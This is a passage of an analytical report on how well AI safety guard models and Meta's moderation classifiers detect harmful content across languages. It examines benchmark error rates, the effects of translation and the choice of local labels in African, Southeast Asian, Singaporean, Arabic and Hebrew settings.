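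They then tested it in 11 low-resource languages left out of training, including Hausa, Pashto, Sinhala and Javanese. Over six translated tests, the larger version's average F1 ranged from 82.6% in Icelandic to 86.3% in Javanese, compared with 86.3% in English. That looks like almost perfect transfer. But three of the tests (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful prompts, so F1 there can't reflect false alarms. Separating them from tests with harmless items changes the picture:

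| Test | English | Average of the 11 languages | Lowest of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests with only harmful prompts | 88.7% | 89.0% | 87.0% (Icelandic) |
| JBB-Judge | 88.7% | 86.6% | 82.4% (Icelandic) |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.2% | 81.3% | 78.0% (Icelandic) |
| JBB-Behaviors | 78.1% | 73.7% | 68.6% (Thai) |

CREST caught harmful prompts about as well in the new languages as in English, and all of its losses came on tests that penalize false alarms. Half the prompts in JBB-Behaviors are harmless, so a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 score of 67%, and CREST scored 68.6% in Thai. If CREST caught 90% of the harmful prompts in both English and Thai, its F1 scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 41% of the harmless prompts in English and 72% in Thai. These are only estimates, because Bansal and Mishra don't report false-positive rates.

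The variety of training languages may matter more than which languages are chosen. In smaller experiments, a model trained on Hindi alone averaged 86.3% on a group of South Asian languages, one trained on Chinese alone averaged 82.7%, and one trained on both averaged 87.6%. The model trained on both also did best on East and South-East Asian languages. Training on two unrelated languages similarly helped the fake-speech detectors.

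In Sindhi, a low-resource language, the model trained on neighbouring Hindi did about as well as one trained on Sindhi (86.1% versus 85.6%). But the Sindhi training and test prompts were both machine translations, so examples written by Sindhi speakers could still be useful.

### Misses and false alarms by language

Few papers on guards give both error rates by language. *HaloGuard 1.0* does, for a guard with training data in 46 languages:

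| Languages | Harmless prompts flagged, small version | Harmful prompts missed, small version | Harmless prompts flagged, large version | Harmful prompts missed, large version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| "Indic" | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
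| "Southeast Asian" | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The last two groups have more of both errors, but false alarms are by far the larger problem. Someone who asks a harmless question in one of these languages is more likely than not to be flagged. This is hard to see from the F1 scores, about 66% for the small version and 87% in English, because a guard that flagged everything would score about 60% on a test with this mix of prompts.

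The "Indic" group almost certainly contains only Hindi, and the "Southeast Asian" group only Thai. The overall averages match the reported figures exactly if the groups are made up of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, which include no other Indic or Southeast Asian languages. This test and PolyGuardPrompts are probably the same, although the report describes this one as internal and separate, and treats their identical average scores as reassuring.

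*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem to a shortage of harmful training examples, stating that their share is smallest in the Indic (28.7%) and South-East Asian (30.1%) data. But its own figures show smaller shares for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for European languages (26.7%), and the guard does much better on both groups. The company also suggests that the Indic and South-East Asian data have too few examples near the border between safe and unsafe. That may be right, but the company didn't test it by adding more.

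A higher threshold for Hindi and Thai would reduce the false alarms, at the cost of more misses. The study by Du and colleagues gives some idea of how far such adjustments can go. For each of their 25 models they found the confidence level above which 95% of its English answers were correct. At the same level, only 90% of the Tamil answers were correct. With 500 labelled examples in each language to set a new level, accuracy returned to about 95%, and even 50 examples helped. But restoring 95% in Tamil meant leaving 40% of the items undecided, compared with 15% in English. The models were less able to tell right answers from wrong ones in Tamil, and no threshold can fix that. (These figures cover many kinds of question, of which safety was only one.)

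### What translation does to a test

Translating a prompt keeps its subject the same, so if a guard flags the English version and passes the Swahili one, the subject can't be the reason. Separately written prompts don't allow this comparison. Vajjala's classifiers had their best average results on Aya Red-teaming, the only untranslated collection, but there is no way to tell whether this is because its prompts were better written or more blatant.

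But a bad translation can make a harmful prompt harmless, as in the lock example, and a guard that correctly passes it will appear to have missed a harmful prompt. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by having three people rate each of 50 items per language. The translations averaged 81 out of 100 for quality. The majority labels for the English text and its translation agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The same people labelled both versions, though, which makes it easy to give them the same label. Agreement between different people was only 0.46, so they often disagreed about whether a prompt was harmful in the first place.

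A translation can also be too easy. Du and colleagues gave their models the same questions in a human translation and in one by a language model. In all 23 comparisons, the models did better on the language model's version. These are the average accuracies on two general tests of language understanding:

| Test | English original | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
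| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |

The language model's translation hid more than half of the gap on both tests. Du and colleagues think such translations stay close to the English wording, which suits models trained mostly on English. Neither test measures safety, but Du and colleagues' safety results fit the same pattern. Accuracy in Swahili was 37 points lower than in English on toxicity prompts translated by people, but less than two points lower on a version of PolyGuardPrompts translated by a language model. These two sets of prompts test different things, so translation can't explain all of that difference. Still, guards tested only on machine-translated prompts, as CREST was in its 11 new languages, probably look better than they would on ordinary messages.

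Even a perfect translation covers the same harms as the original. Unless someone adapts it, a Thai version of an American test covers the crimes, insults and documents that Americans had in mind. Translations also tend to leave out the way people mix languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that each of its translated examples is in a single language, so they provide little training on Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians write. More broadly, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) concludes that safety benchmarks are still largely designed for well-resourced, English-dominated settings.

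BabelSafe avoids translation by having language models generate prompts directly in each of 13 language settings, based on local AI regulations. Zhao and colleagues ran 11 existing guards on them. "Direct" prompts break or respect a rule openly, while "disguised" ones resemble professional or bureaucratic enquiries:

| Guard | F1 on PolyGuardPrompts | Direct: harmful caught | Direct: harmless flagged | Disguised: harmful caught | Disguised: harmless flagged |
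|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.89 | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| Nemotron v3 | 0.80 | 59% | 16% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.85 | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.73 | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |

Guards that did well on translated prompts missed most of the disguised harmful prompts in BabelSafe, and false alarms were no longer the main problem. The misses can't be attributed to translation, because the rules come from regulations that most of these guards never learned, and English is one of the 13 settings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the only one of the five to receive the relevant rule with each prompt, did far better, which suggests that unfamiliar rules caused many of the misses. All 13 settings use major languages, so the results can't show how the guards would do in Swahili or Hausa. BabelSafe is also not a substitute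 for prompts written by native speakers, because language models produced both its prompts and its labels, and human annotators agreed with the labels 82% of the time.

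## Guard models tested on harms described by African and Southeast Asian writers

Several research teams have built tests around situations in Africa and Southeast Asia to evaluate guard models on more than translated American harms. A guard model can fail these tests because it misinterprets the language, or it can process the language correctly and still fail to detect a harm specific to that country. The evidence for language failures is strong, but the evidence for failures on local harms is weaker than the published numbers suggest. Language models also wrote much of the material presented as local.

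### A harmful request in perfect English

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) includes an English prompt about Thailand that asks for a post insisting that the sky lantern festival does not disturb flights. Llama Guard 3 classified the prompt as safe, but the benchmark labels it harmful, and an annotator commented that it was harmful "for Thai people". Released lanterns can drift into the path of aircraft, so the post would be dangerous misinformation, but to someone who doesn't know this, the prompt looks like a request for tourist publicity.

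Here the guard model needs either some knowledge of Thailand or a rule that covers the case. Translation wouldn't help, because the prompt is already in English.

### UbuntuGuard: giving the guard local rules

A policy-reading guard receives a set of rules with each conversation and judges whether the conversation breaks them, whereas an ordinary guard applies the categories of harm it learned in training. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on conversations about life in six African countries.

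The material began with people. For a Google project, 155 health workers, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and other experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda wrote 8,091 questions meant to trip up a chatbot. Abdullahi and colleagues took a subset of the English ones, and software did most of the rest:

1. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should handle each question.
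2. Two other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, wrote one conversation that follows the rules and one that breaks them.
3. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into 11 African languages.
4. A language model scored the translations, and the researchers kept only pairs in which both the rules and the conversation scored above 70%. They dropped Tumbuka entirely, which left Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

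In one conversation, a Nigerian woman asks about becoming a pastor, having heard that pastors are rich. The chatbot says that starting her own ministry can be lucrative, which breaks a rule against presenting the job as a path to quick wealth. The reply contains no violence, hate or crime, so a guard that checks for those has nothing to flag.

Abdullahi and colleagues ran each guard in three conditions. In the first, everything is in English. In the "cross-lingual" condition, the conversation is in an African language but the rules stay in English. In "full localization", both are in the African language. These are some of the F1 scores:

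| Model | Type | English | Cross-lingual | Full localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | English-only guard | 36.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | English-only guard | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| PolyGuard | Multilingual guard | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| DynaGuard | Policy-reading guard | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Policy-reading guard | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
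| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | Policy-reading guard | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen (32B) | General-purpose model | 98.6% | 80.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek (671B) | General-purpose model | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had the best English score, 98.56%, although the paper's text attributes it to a smaller one. Its score fell by 17.7 points when the conversations were in African languages, and by 25.3 points when both the conversations and the rules were. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the guard models, scored 97.26% in English and fell by 12.4 and 19.0 points under the same two conditions.

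About half the conversations break the rules, so a program that flagged everything would score roughly 67%. The two English-only guards scored well below that even in English, mainly because their categories don't match the rules. In African languages, NeMoGuard must have missed nearly every violation.

The name "full localization" is misleading because the scenarios and rules are essentially the same in all three conditions, and only the language changes. The drops in score therefore reflect problems with language, including any mistakes by Google Translate. The English scores suggest that good models can apply a local rule once it is written down, though violations that a model generated on request may be easier to spot than real ones.

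Translation errors probably explain part of the second fall. The rules translated much worse than the conversations. In Igbo, for example, the average quality score was 43% for the rules and 92% for the conversations, and only 98 of 388 pairs passed the filter. Keeping the rules in English would be safer for most of these models, though DynaGuard did better with translated rules.

With translated rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse than the smaller one. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training tied it too closely to English, since the general-purpose model it came from scored higher, at 64.6%. But at the smaller size, the safety-trained model did better than the general-purpose one, so the explanation needs evidence from more than these two pairs.

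### The same African prompts in two languages

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) also tests the same content across languages, with about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages and in English. The languages include Amharic, Oromo, Shona and Wolof, which UbuntuGuard lacks, and Twi, a variety of Akan, which UbuntuGuard partly covers. The prompts come in sets of two harmless and two harmful ones about the same local situation. One set includes a harmless question about how to register a charity in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and a harmful request for a fraudulent appeal on behalf of refugees there.

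Nearly half the guards had F1 scores of 53.1% or less. This score is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe prompts, so tossing a coin would give about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones.

The prompts themselves weren't too hard, since a nine-billion-parameter general-purpose model with extra training on African languages scored 90.6%. A smaller version of the model did slightly better in African languages than in English. Harms such as fraud are similar across countries, so the guards' main weakness seems to be in processing the languages. The natural remedy is to build guards on a base model trained in those languages, as the results on translated prompts also suggested.

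### SEA-SafeguardBench: three kinds of prompt

SEA-SafeguardBench makes it possible to vary the content as well as the language. It has 21,640 samples (13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses) in English, Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese, all of which people wrote or checked. There are three subsets:

- The general subset takes 600 prompts and responses from existing English tests. Google's software translated them and native speakers edited the results.
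- For the "in-the-wild" subset, native speakers wrote harmless and harmful prompts about local festivals, food, public figures and so on, in English and their own language.
- The "content generation" subset asks for material that promotes or explains things people should not do in a particular country. A language model filled in templates, GPT-4o wrote the responses, and professional translators translated both.

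The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which average a guard's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) over all detection rates. A perfect guard scores 100%, and random scores give an AUPRC equal to the proportion of harmful items. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the seven other languages:

| Model | General prompts | General responses | In-the-wild prompts | Content generation prompts | Content generation responses |
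|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 93.9 / 90.4 | 92.1 / 86.8 | 97.3 / 95.7 | 56.7 / 47.4 | 67.1 / 64.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 86.0 / 83.2 | 78.2 / 77.1 | 97.2 / 95.3 | 52.2 / 55.7 | 56.5 / 54.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 94.1 / 90.6 | 91.3 / 89.8 | 96.3 / 95.3 | 55.0 / 45.9 | 72.6 / 72.9 |
| SEA-LION (27B) | 90.9 / 88.5 | 85.0 / 85.2 | 98.2 / 97.4 | 65.4 / 64.7 | 68.7 / 63.8 |
| Random scores | 58 | 42 | 50 | 22 | 38 |

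(I worked out the last row from the published label counts. SEA-LION is a general-purpose model with extra training on Southeast Asian text.)

Changing only the language cost between 5.4 and 6.1 points on average, for prompts and responses alike. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages.

The guards in the table did better on the in-the-wild prompts than on the general ones, so local subject matter alone did not visibly hurt their performance. The intent of the in-the-wild prompts is usually clear, even to someone who has never heard of the festival.

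Average AUPRC was about 36 points lower on the content generation prompts than on the general prompts, even in English. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of local norms. But only 22% of the content generation prompts count as harmful, compared with 58% of the general ones, and AUPRC falls when harmful items are rarer. If a guard's scores follow bell curves, one with an AUPRC of 88% on the general prompts (the average in English) would get about 65% with the new mix, even if it separated harmful from harmless prompts equally well. The actual average is 52%. By this rough estimate, about 23 points of the fall come from the mix and about 13 from harder prompts.

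The proportions are similar for responses, so the 21-point fall there is more meaningful. However, annotators could also label an item "sensitive", meaning that it might upset some people without being harmful. Tasawong and colleagues count sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive responses as harmful. About 85% of the "harmful" responses in this subset are only sensitive, so a low score mostly means that a guard let through text that might upset some people.

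A smaller experiment by Tasawong and colleagues tested the role of local knowledge more directly. They told three general-purpose models to consider the norms of the country in question. On content generation prompts in regional languages, SEA-LION's score rose by 7.3 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 1.5 and Llama 3.3's by 2.7. This suggests that telling a model to consider a country's norms doesn't help much if it hasn't learned them.

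Some errors that look like gaps in a guard model's knowledge may come from badly set thresholds. Llama Guard 3 ranked the English in-the-wild prompts almost perfectly, yet its F1 on those about Thai topics was only 48.7%. For this guard and ShieldGemma, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. Lowering the threshold would take much less work than retraining, so it makes sense to try that first.

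### SEA-Guard: training on regional material

The same team then trained a guard model for Southeast Asia, described in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026). Its training set has 870,000 examples per language and covers 53 topics, such as food, festivals and politics. SEA-LION generated the prompts, and four models generated the responses.

A language model also supplied the labels. It judged each item ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1), and the average became the harm score:

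harm score = sum over the five steps of (value of the step × share of the ten judgements)

The score is the average of repeated judgements, so six of "sensitive" (0.5) and four of "harmful" (1) give 0.7. Scores above 0.66 count as harmful and scores below 0.33 as safe. Averaging gives borderline items middling scores, whereas a single judgement tends to be overconfident.

Thirty-two native speakers each checked 100 examples. They found about 8% were low quality because of bad writing or wrong labels, and most of these were in Burmese. The rest had correct labels, though some were awkwardly written.

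The largest SEA-Guard scored 59.7% on the content generation prompts in English and 61.7% in the regional languages, while Qwen3Guard scored 54.2% in English and 47.6% in the regional languages. Regional training thus removed the language gap on these prompts, but it improved the English score by only 5.5 points. SEA-Guard also did well on general prompts, although its training included no general safety data.

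The comparison on cultural prompts includes only other guards. SEA-LION, the model that generated SEA-Guard's training prompts, had already scored 65.4% and 64.7% on the same subset without being trained as a guard. SEA-Guard may still be the more practical choice, because it is less than half the size of SEA-LION and did better on responses. SEA-Guard's developers also designed the benchmark and used the same three labels for both, which probably favours it over guards trained on other definitions of harm.

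### LionGuard 2 and Singlish

Everyday writing in Singapore often mixes English with Malay, Chinese and Tamil. This mix, known as Singlish, has its own insults, which a translator unfamiliar with local usage could miss. *LionGuard* (2024) gives the example of "ceca", the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, which has become a slur for Indians.

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built *LionGuard 2*, a guard model for this setting that the Singapore government uses. It combines an OpenAI encoder with a small classifier trained on 26,207 examples, most of them comments from local forums.

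The best evidence that local data helps comes from training the same classifier on different datasets. Its average F1 was 80.3% when trained on local comments alone, 45.3% on public English datasets alone, and 81.5% on both. Machine translation made results worse. On one Tamil test, adding translated Malay and Tamil comments to Singlish-only training data reduced a classifier's score from 50.9% to 23.1%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations lost the toxicity of the originals.

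The comparison with other guards is less convincing. LionGuard 2 scored 88.1% on the Singlish part of RabakBench, and the next best system, Amazon's, scored 69.6%. But the same team built RabakBench, and its texts come from online forums, as does most of LionGuard 2's training data. *Lost in Localization* (2025) describes the benchmark, which has about 5,300 items. On 391 new cases that native speakers wrote by hand, LionGuard 2 led in Chinese and Malay but scored only 41.1% in Tamil. Microsoft's guard scored slightly higher overall on these cases, at 74.2% against LionGuard 2's 72.7%.

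LionGuard 2, a guard model built for Singapore, does not work equally well across Southeast Asia. On SEA-SafeguardBench's in-the-wild prompts, it scored 95.8% in English but 78.5% in the other languages, most of which it was not designed to support.

### Who decides what is harmful?

The people and software behind the labels differ a great deal between these tests:

| Test | Who wrote the items | Who chose the labels | Agreement |
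|---|---|---|---|
| UbuntuGuard | Experts (questions); language models (rules and conversations) | Language models, told to follow or break the rules | Not measured |
| AfriGuard | Grok 3 | Three native speakers per language | 0.985 on average |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, in-the-wild | Native speakers | The writers | Not reported |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, content generation | Language models, from templates | Four annotators per item | Good for "safe" and "harmful", poor for "sensitive" |

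UbuntuGuard has the least human checking. Four volunteers, speakers of Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, each reviewed 20 translated pairs, and nobody checked the other six languages. The 155 experts supplied the questions, but the criteria for a good answer in Nigeria or Malawi came from GPT-5.

AfriGuard's annotators agreed almost too well. Krippendorff's alpha is exactly 1 in four of the ten languages, which means that three people gave the same label to every prompt. Kumar and colleagues' raters reached only 0.46 on ordinary safety prompts. One reason for AfriGuard's high agreement is that Azime and colleagues asked annotators to review their work where agreement was low. Another is probably that Grok 3 wrote blatant examples, in which case the test contains few cases where local judgement matters.

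SEA-SafeguardBench used 50 annotators, all students at leading universities who had passed an English test. Its content generation subset uses Meta's list of 14 hazards plus a rule about local customs. Annotators labelled 4% of the prompts about Myanmar harmful, compared with 40% of those about the Philippines. The two countries' lists of forbidden things differ, so it is unclear whether the Filipino annotators were stricter or had more harmful prompts to judge.

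National law can also determine a label. LionGuard 2's definition of hate covers traits that Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines protect, such as race, religion and disability. Sexuality isn't among them, so an attack on gay people counts as an insult. The guard should still flag it, but a company that blocks hate and tolerates insults would treat it differently in Singapore than elsewhere.

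People within one country disagree too. Criticising Thailand's royal family is legal, but insulting it has legal consequences. Tasawong and colleagues found that annotators might disagree on whether such criticism is safe. When there is no clear majority, the researchers label the item "sensitive" and count it as safe if it is a prompt and harmful if it is a response. A guard model that followed this scheme would let a Thai user ask for lawful criticism of the monarchy and then block the answer.

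## Facebook's Arabic and Hebrew moderation in May 2021

Guard models for language models are fairly new, but Facebook has run safety classifiers on users' posts for years. In May 2021, it was moderating posts from two populations in conflict, and it had a hostile-speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew.

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, escalated into Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Civil society groups complained that Facebook and Instagram were restricting Palestinian speech, and that antisemitic posts and incitement were spreading. The Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, called for an independent study of whether moderation in Arabic and Hebrew was biased. Facebook's parent company, which renamed itself Meta that October, commissioned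 the consultancy BSR to carry out the study, published as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022). Meta chose the reviewers and supplied the internal data, but the findings are critical of the company.

### Errors in both directions

BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, and reviewed internal data and individual cases. It concluded that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user (false positives) and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules (misses). Both errors occurred in both languages, however. Meta also wrongly removed posts by Israelis and missed Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis or praised Hamas.

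BSR published no error rates. It says that Meta's data were good enough to check its impressions but not for "detailed and formal external disclosure". The comparison per user also isn't a comparison of false-positive rates, because

wrongful removals per user = harmless posts per user × false-positive rate

If Arabic speakers posted twice as much as Hebrew speakers during the crisis, the same false-positive rate would have produced twice as many wrongful removals per person. BSR adjusted for the number of speakers, but it had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. The evidence on missed violations is weaker still because Meta had no measure of them, so BSR relied on internal documents and staff accounts.

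Some later accounts state the findings more firmly than BSR did. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) describes the review as an audit that found a violation of Palestinians' human rights. BSR asked readers not to treat the review as an audit. It wrote that Meta's actions "appear to have had an adverse human rights impact", a term it says doesn't imply a legal breach. BSR found no intentional bias, but it did find several cases of unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

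### No classifier for Hebrew

Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic, such as hate speech and calls for violence, but no working equivalent for Hebrew. Its software flagged potentially rule-breaking posts without a prior report far more often in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributes this difference largely to the missing classifier and to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations.

Because Facebook had no classifier for hostile posts in Hebrew, Hebrew speakers ran no risk of being wrongly flagged by one, but no automated system stopped those posts either. A classifier that passed every post would have had the same error rates, with no false positives and a detection rate of zero. Users could still report hostile posts, but Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

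Benchmarks can't reveal this kind of failure, because they need a classifier to test. A table of guard models' scores in 17 languages leaves out the languages for which a company has no guard. Facebook had similar gaps in languages other than Hebrew. According to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), internal documents showed that moderators in India never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group, because the company lacked moderators and filters for Hindi and Bengali.

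Benchmarks also classify a missed harmful post by its language, but the people harmed are those the post attacks. BSR found incitement against Palestinians, Arab Israelis and Jewish Israelis, and hatred of Jewish communities abroad. When Meta missed a Hebrew post calling for attacks on Palestinians, the people harmed could be the same people whose posts it was wrongly removing.

### Dialects, reviewers and a blocked hashtag

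Spoken Arabic differs a great deal between countries, and BSR thinks Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. One reason is that the dialect is less common. The other is a loop between the classifier and the people who check its work:

1. Meta sends a Palestinian post to an Arabic-speaking reviewer from elsewhere.
2. The reviewer misreads a local expression as a threat and removes the post.
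3. That decision becomes a training example labelled as a violation.
4. The classifier learns to flag the expression in other posts.

More training data from the same reviewers would only reinforce the mistake. A test set they had labelled would hide it, because the classifier's outputs would match their labels. Hebrew moderation had less of this problem, since Hebrew is more standardised and the Hebrew reviewers mostly knew the context. But BSR didn't measure the classifier's accuracy by dialect, and elsewhere it lists the higher error rate only as a possible cause for Meta to investigate.

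The most conspicuous error involved no machine learning. An employee at an outsourcing provider added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while updating it from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. People were using the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered on 7 May. The block hid the hashtag from search results altogether.

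Meta's rules also caused some removals. They banned praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which draws on US terrorism designations, and made no exception for praising such a group's work as a government. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians could break this rule with political comments that would have been allowed about most other governments, and a classifier that applied the rules perfectly would still have removed those posts.

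| Cause | Main effect | Where the problem lay |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker performance on Palestinian Arabic (suspected) | Wrongful removals | Classifier, partly because of reviewers' labels |
| No working Hebrew classifier | Misses | Organisation |
| Reviewers unfamiliar with the dialect (suspected) | Wrongful removals | Organisation |
| Too few reviewers, especially for Hebrew | Misses | Organisation |
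| #AlAqsa on the block list | Harmless posts hidden | Organisation |
| Ban on praising Hamas as a government | Removal of political speech | Rules and US law |

Only the first of these would lower a classifier's score on a benchmark. (The division is a little artificial, because a company also decides how much to spend on a classifier's training data.)

Each removal could also add a strike to the user's account, and strikes could make the account harder to find or push its posts down in other people's feeds. Strikes under the rules on dangerous organisations carried especially heavy penalties. A successful appeal cancelled the strike, but wrongful strikes stayed on the accounts of people who never appealed. Benchmarks count every false positive equally, so they don't reflect that a wrongful removal could reduce the audience for a journalist's later reports during a war.

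### What became of the Hebrew classifier

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its reply, Meta (2022) promised to carry out ten and parts of four more, said it was considering six, and rejected one, which was to fund research on counterterrorism law and moderation. It added that replying did not mean it accepted BSR's findings. Staff at outsourcing firms now needed approval from Meta's own experts to add words to block lists. Meta had also launched a Hebrew classifier, but warned that classifiers need so much data that they are harder to keep accurate in less widely spoken languages.

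A year later, the month before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, Meta (2023) marked the recommendation on Hebrew classifiers "Complete". According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Intercept, Meta had acknowledged internally that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it didn't have enough data for it to work adequately. An extract from that report, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), also says that Meta's tools had struggled with Palestinian Arabic. The Hebrew classifier may have been running on Facebook posts, so both statements about it can be true, but "Complete" evidently didn't mean that Hebrew speech had the same coverage as Arabic.

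It is not known whether the classifier works well where Meta does use it. Nadim Nashif, who runs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, told The Intercept that it seemed "very ineffective", because the group had received hundreds of reports of Hebrew incitement that was still online. Those reports show that the classifier missed some incitement, but not how often. In ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), 12 organisations complained that Meta was still not adequately moderating hostile speech in Hebrew.

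Meta may not have had a reliable figure for the accuracy of its Hebrew moderation. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) describes a system in which experts recheck decisions by moderators and software to produce an accuracy score. The system covered Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai, but the documents described this scoring as "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions. The former employee blamed a shortage of reviewers who knew Hebrew and said Hebrew checks were ad hoc. Meta replied that it had several ways of measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including Hebrew-speaking reviewers. Meta hasn't given the results in any of its progress reports on BSR's recommendations.

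The classifier may matter less now. In January 2025 Meta began to rely more on users' reports and less on its own searches for hateful content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. If that change applies equally to Hebrew and Arabic, it reduces automatic detection in both languages and so narrows the difference between them.

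### A threshold of 25%

In the same weeks of October 2023, Meta set different thresholds for different populations, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. Meta's software normally needed 80% confidence that a comment was hostile before hiding it. As hostile comments surged, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, among other places, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone.

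If the confidence scores are accurate, one in five comments scoring around 80% is harmless, compared with three in four scoring around 25%. The lower threshold would have hidden many harmless comments, and probably even more if the classifier is less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, as BSR suspected. In Israel, the new threshold presumably had no effect on hostile comments in Hebrew, because the Hebrew classifier wasn't running on them.

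Meta said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to get results like those elsewhere. There is some logic to this. If 2% of comments in one region are hostile and 4% in another, and the classifier catches half of them in both, the second region is left with twice as many hostile comments. To match the first region, the classifier would have to catch three quarters of them, which requires a lower threshold and therefore produces more false positives. Meta could aim for about the same amount of remaining hostility in both regions or the same false-positive rate. It chose the first, so more harmless Palestinian comments were wrongly flagged. Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but according to an Oversight Board decision reproduced by CYRILLA, it hadn't returned them to their earlier levels by 11 December.

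### Arabic dialects since the review

BSR had also asked Meta to assess whether it could build a classifier specifically for Arabic dialects. Meta experimented with one, then settled for software that identifies a post's dialect. This helps send posts to suitable reviewers, but it doesn't detect whether they are hostile.

In its next report, Meta (2024) said it had added moderators or other resources for Hebrew after October 2023 but was still working on dialect routing, which sends posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. It launched the routing system in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, according to its final update (Meta, 2025). Routing could also improve the classifier, since better reviewer decisions make better training labels, but Meta says only that it "expects" fewer errors and gives no figures from before or after the change.

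In its final update, Meta counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it says it was already following before the review. Meta abandoned a plan to track how much hate speech attacks particular groups, citing limited resources. BSR had recommended the tracking because Meta couldn't tell whether antisemitic content had increased in May 2021.

*The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026), published by 7amleh, is the latest detailed account from outside Meta. It is independent of the company but not neutral, because 7amleh campaigns on the issue and the report's title states its conclusion. Cristiano analysed 3,520 complaints that Facebook and Instagram users had sent to 7amleh. 7amleh appealed 2,828 of these cases to Meta, which restored the content or account in 927, about a third. This share isn't a false-positive rate, because people reported only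 the decisions they thought were wrong. Cristiano acknowledges that the complaints can't show whether Meta makes more mistakes with Palestinian content than with other content.

Cristiano argues that moderation became less accurate after 7 October 2023, since Meta restored 17 cases from before that date and 330 from after it. But these figures count only cases in which Meta gave a clear reply, which leaves out 580 of the 927 restorations. Cristiano's other tables imply that at least 220 of those 580 came from before October 2023, so Meta had evidently been reversing many decisions without explanation. Accuracy may still have fallen, especially with the lower thresholds, but much of the apparent rise in restorations could come from Meta giving clear replies more often.

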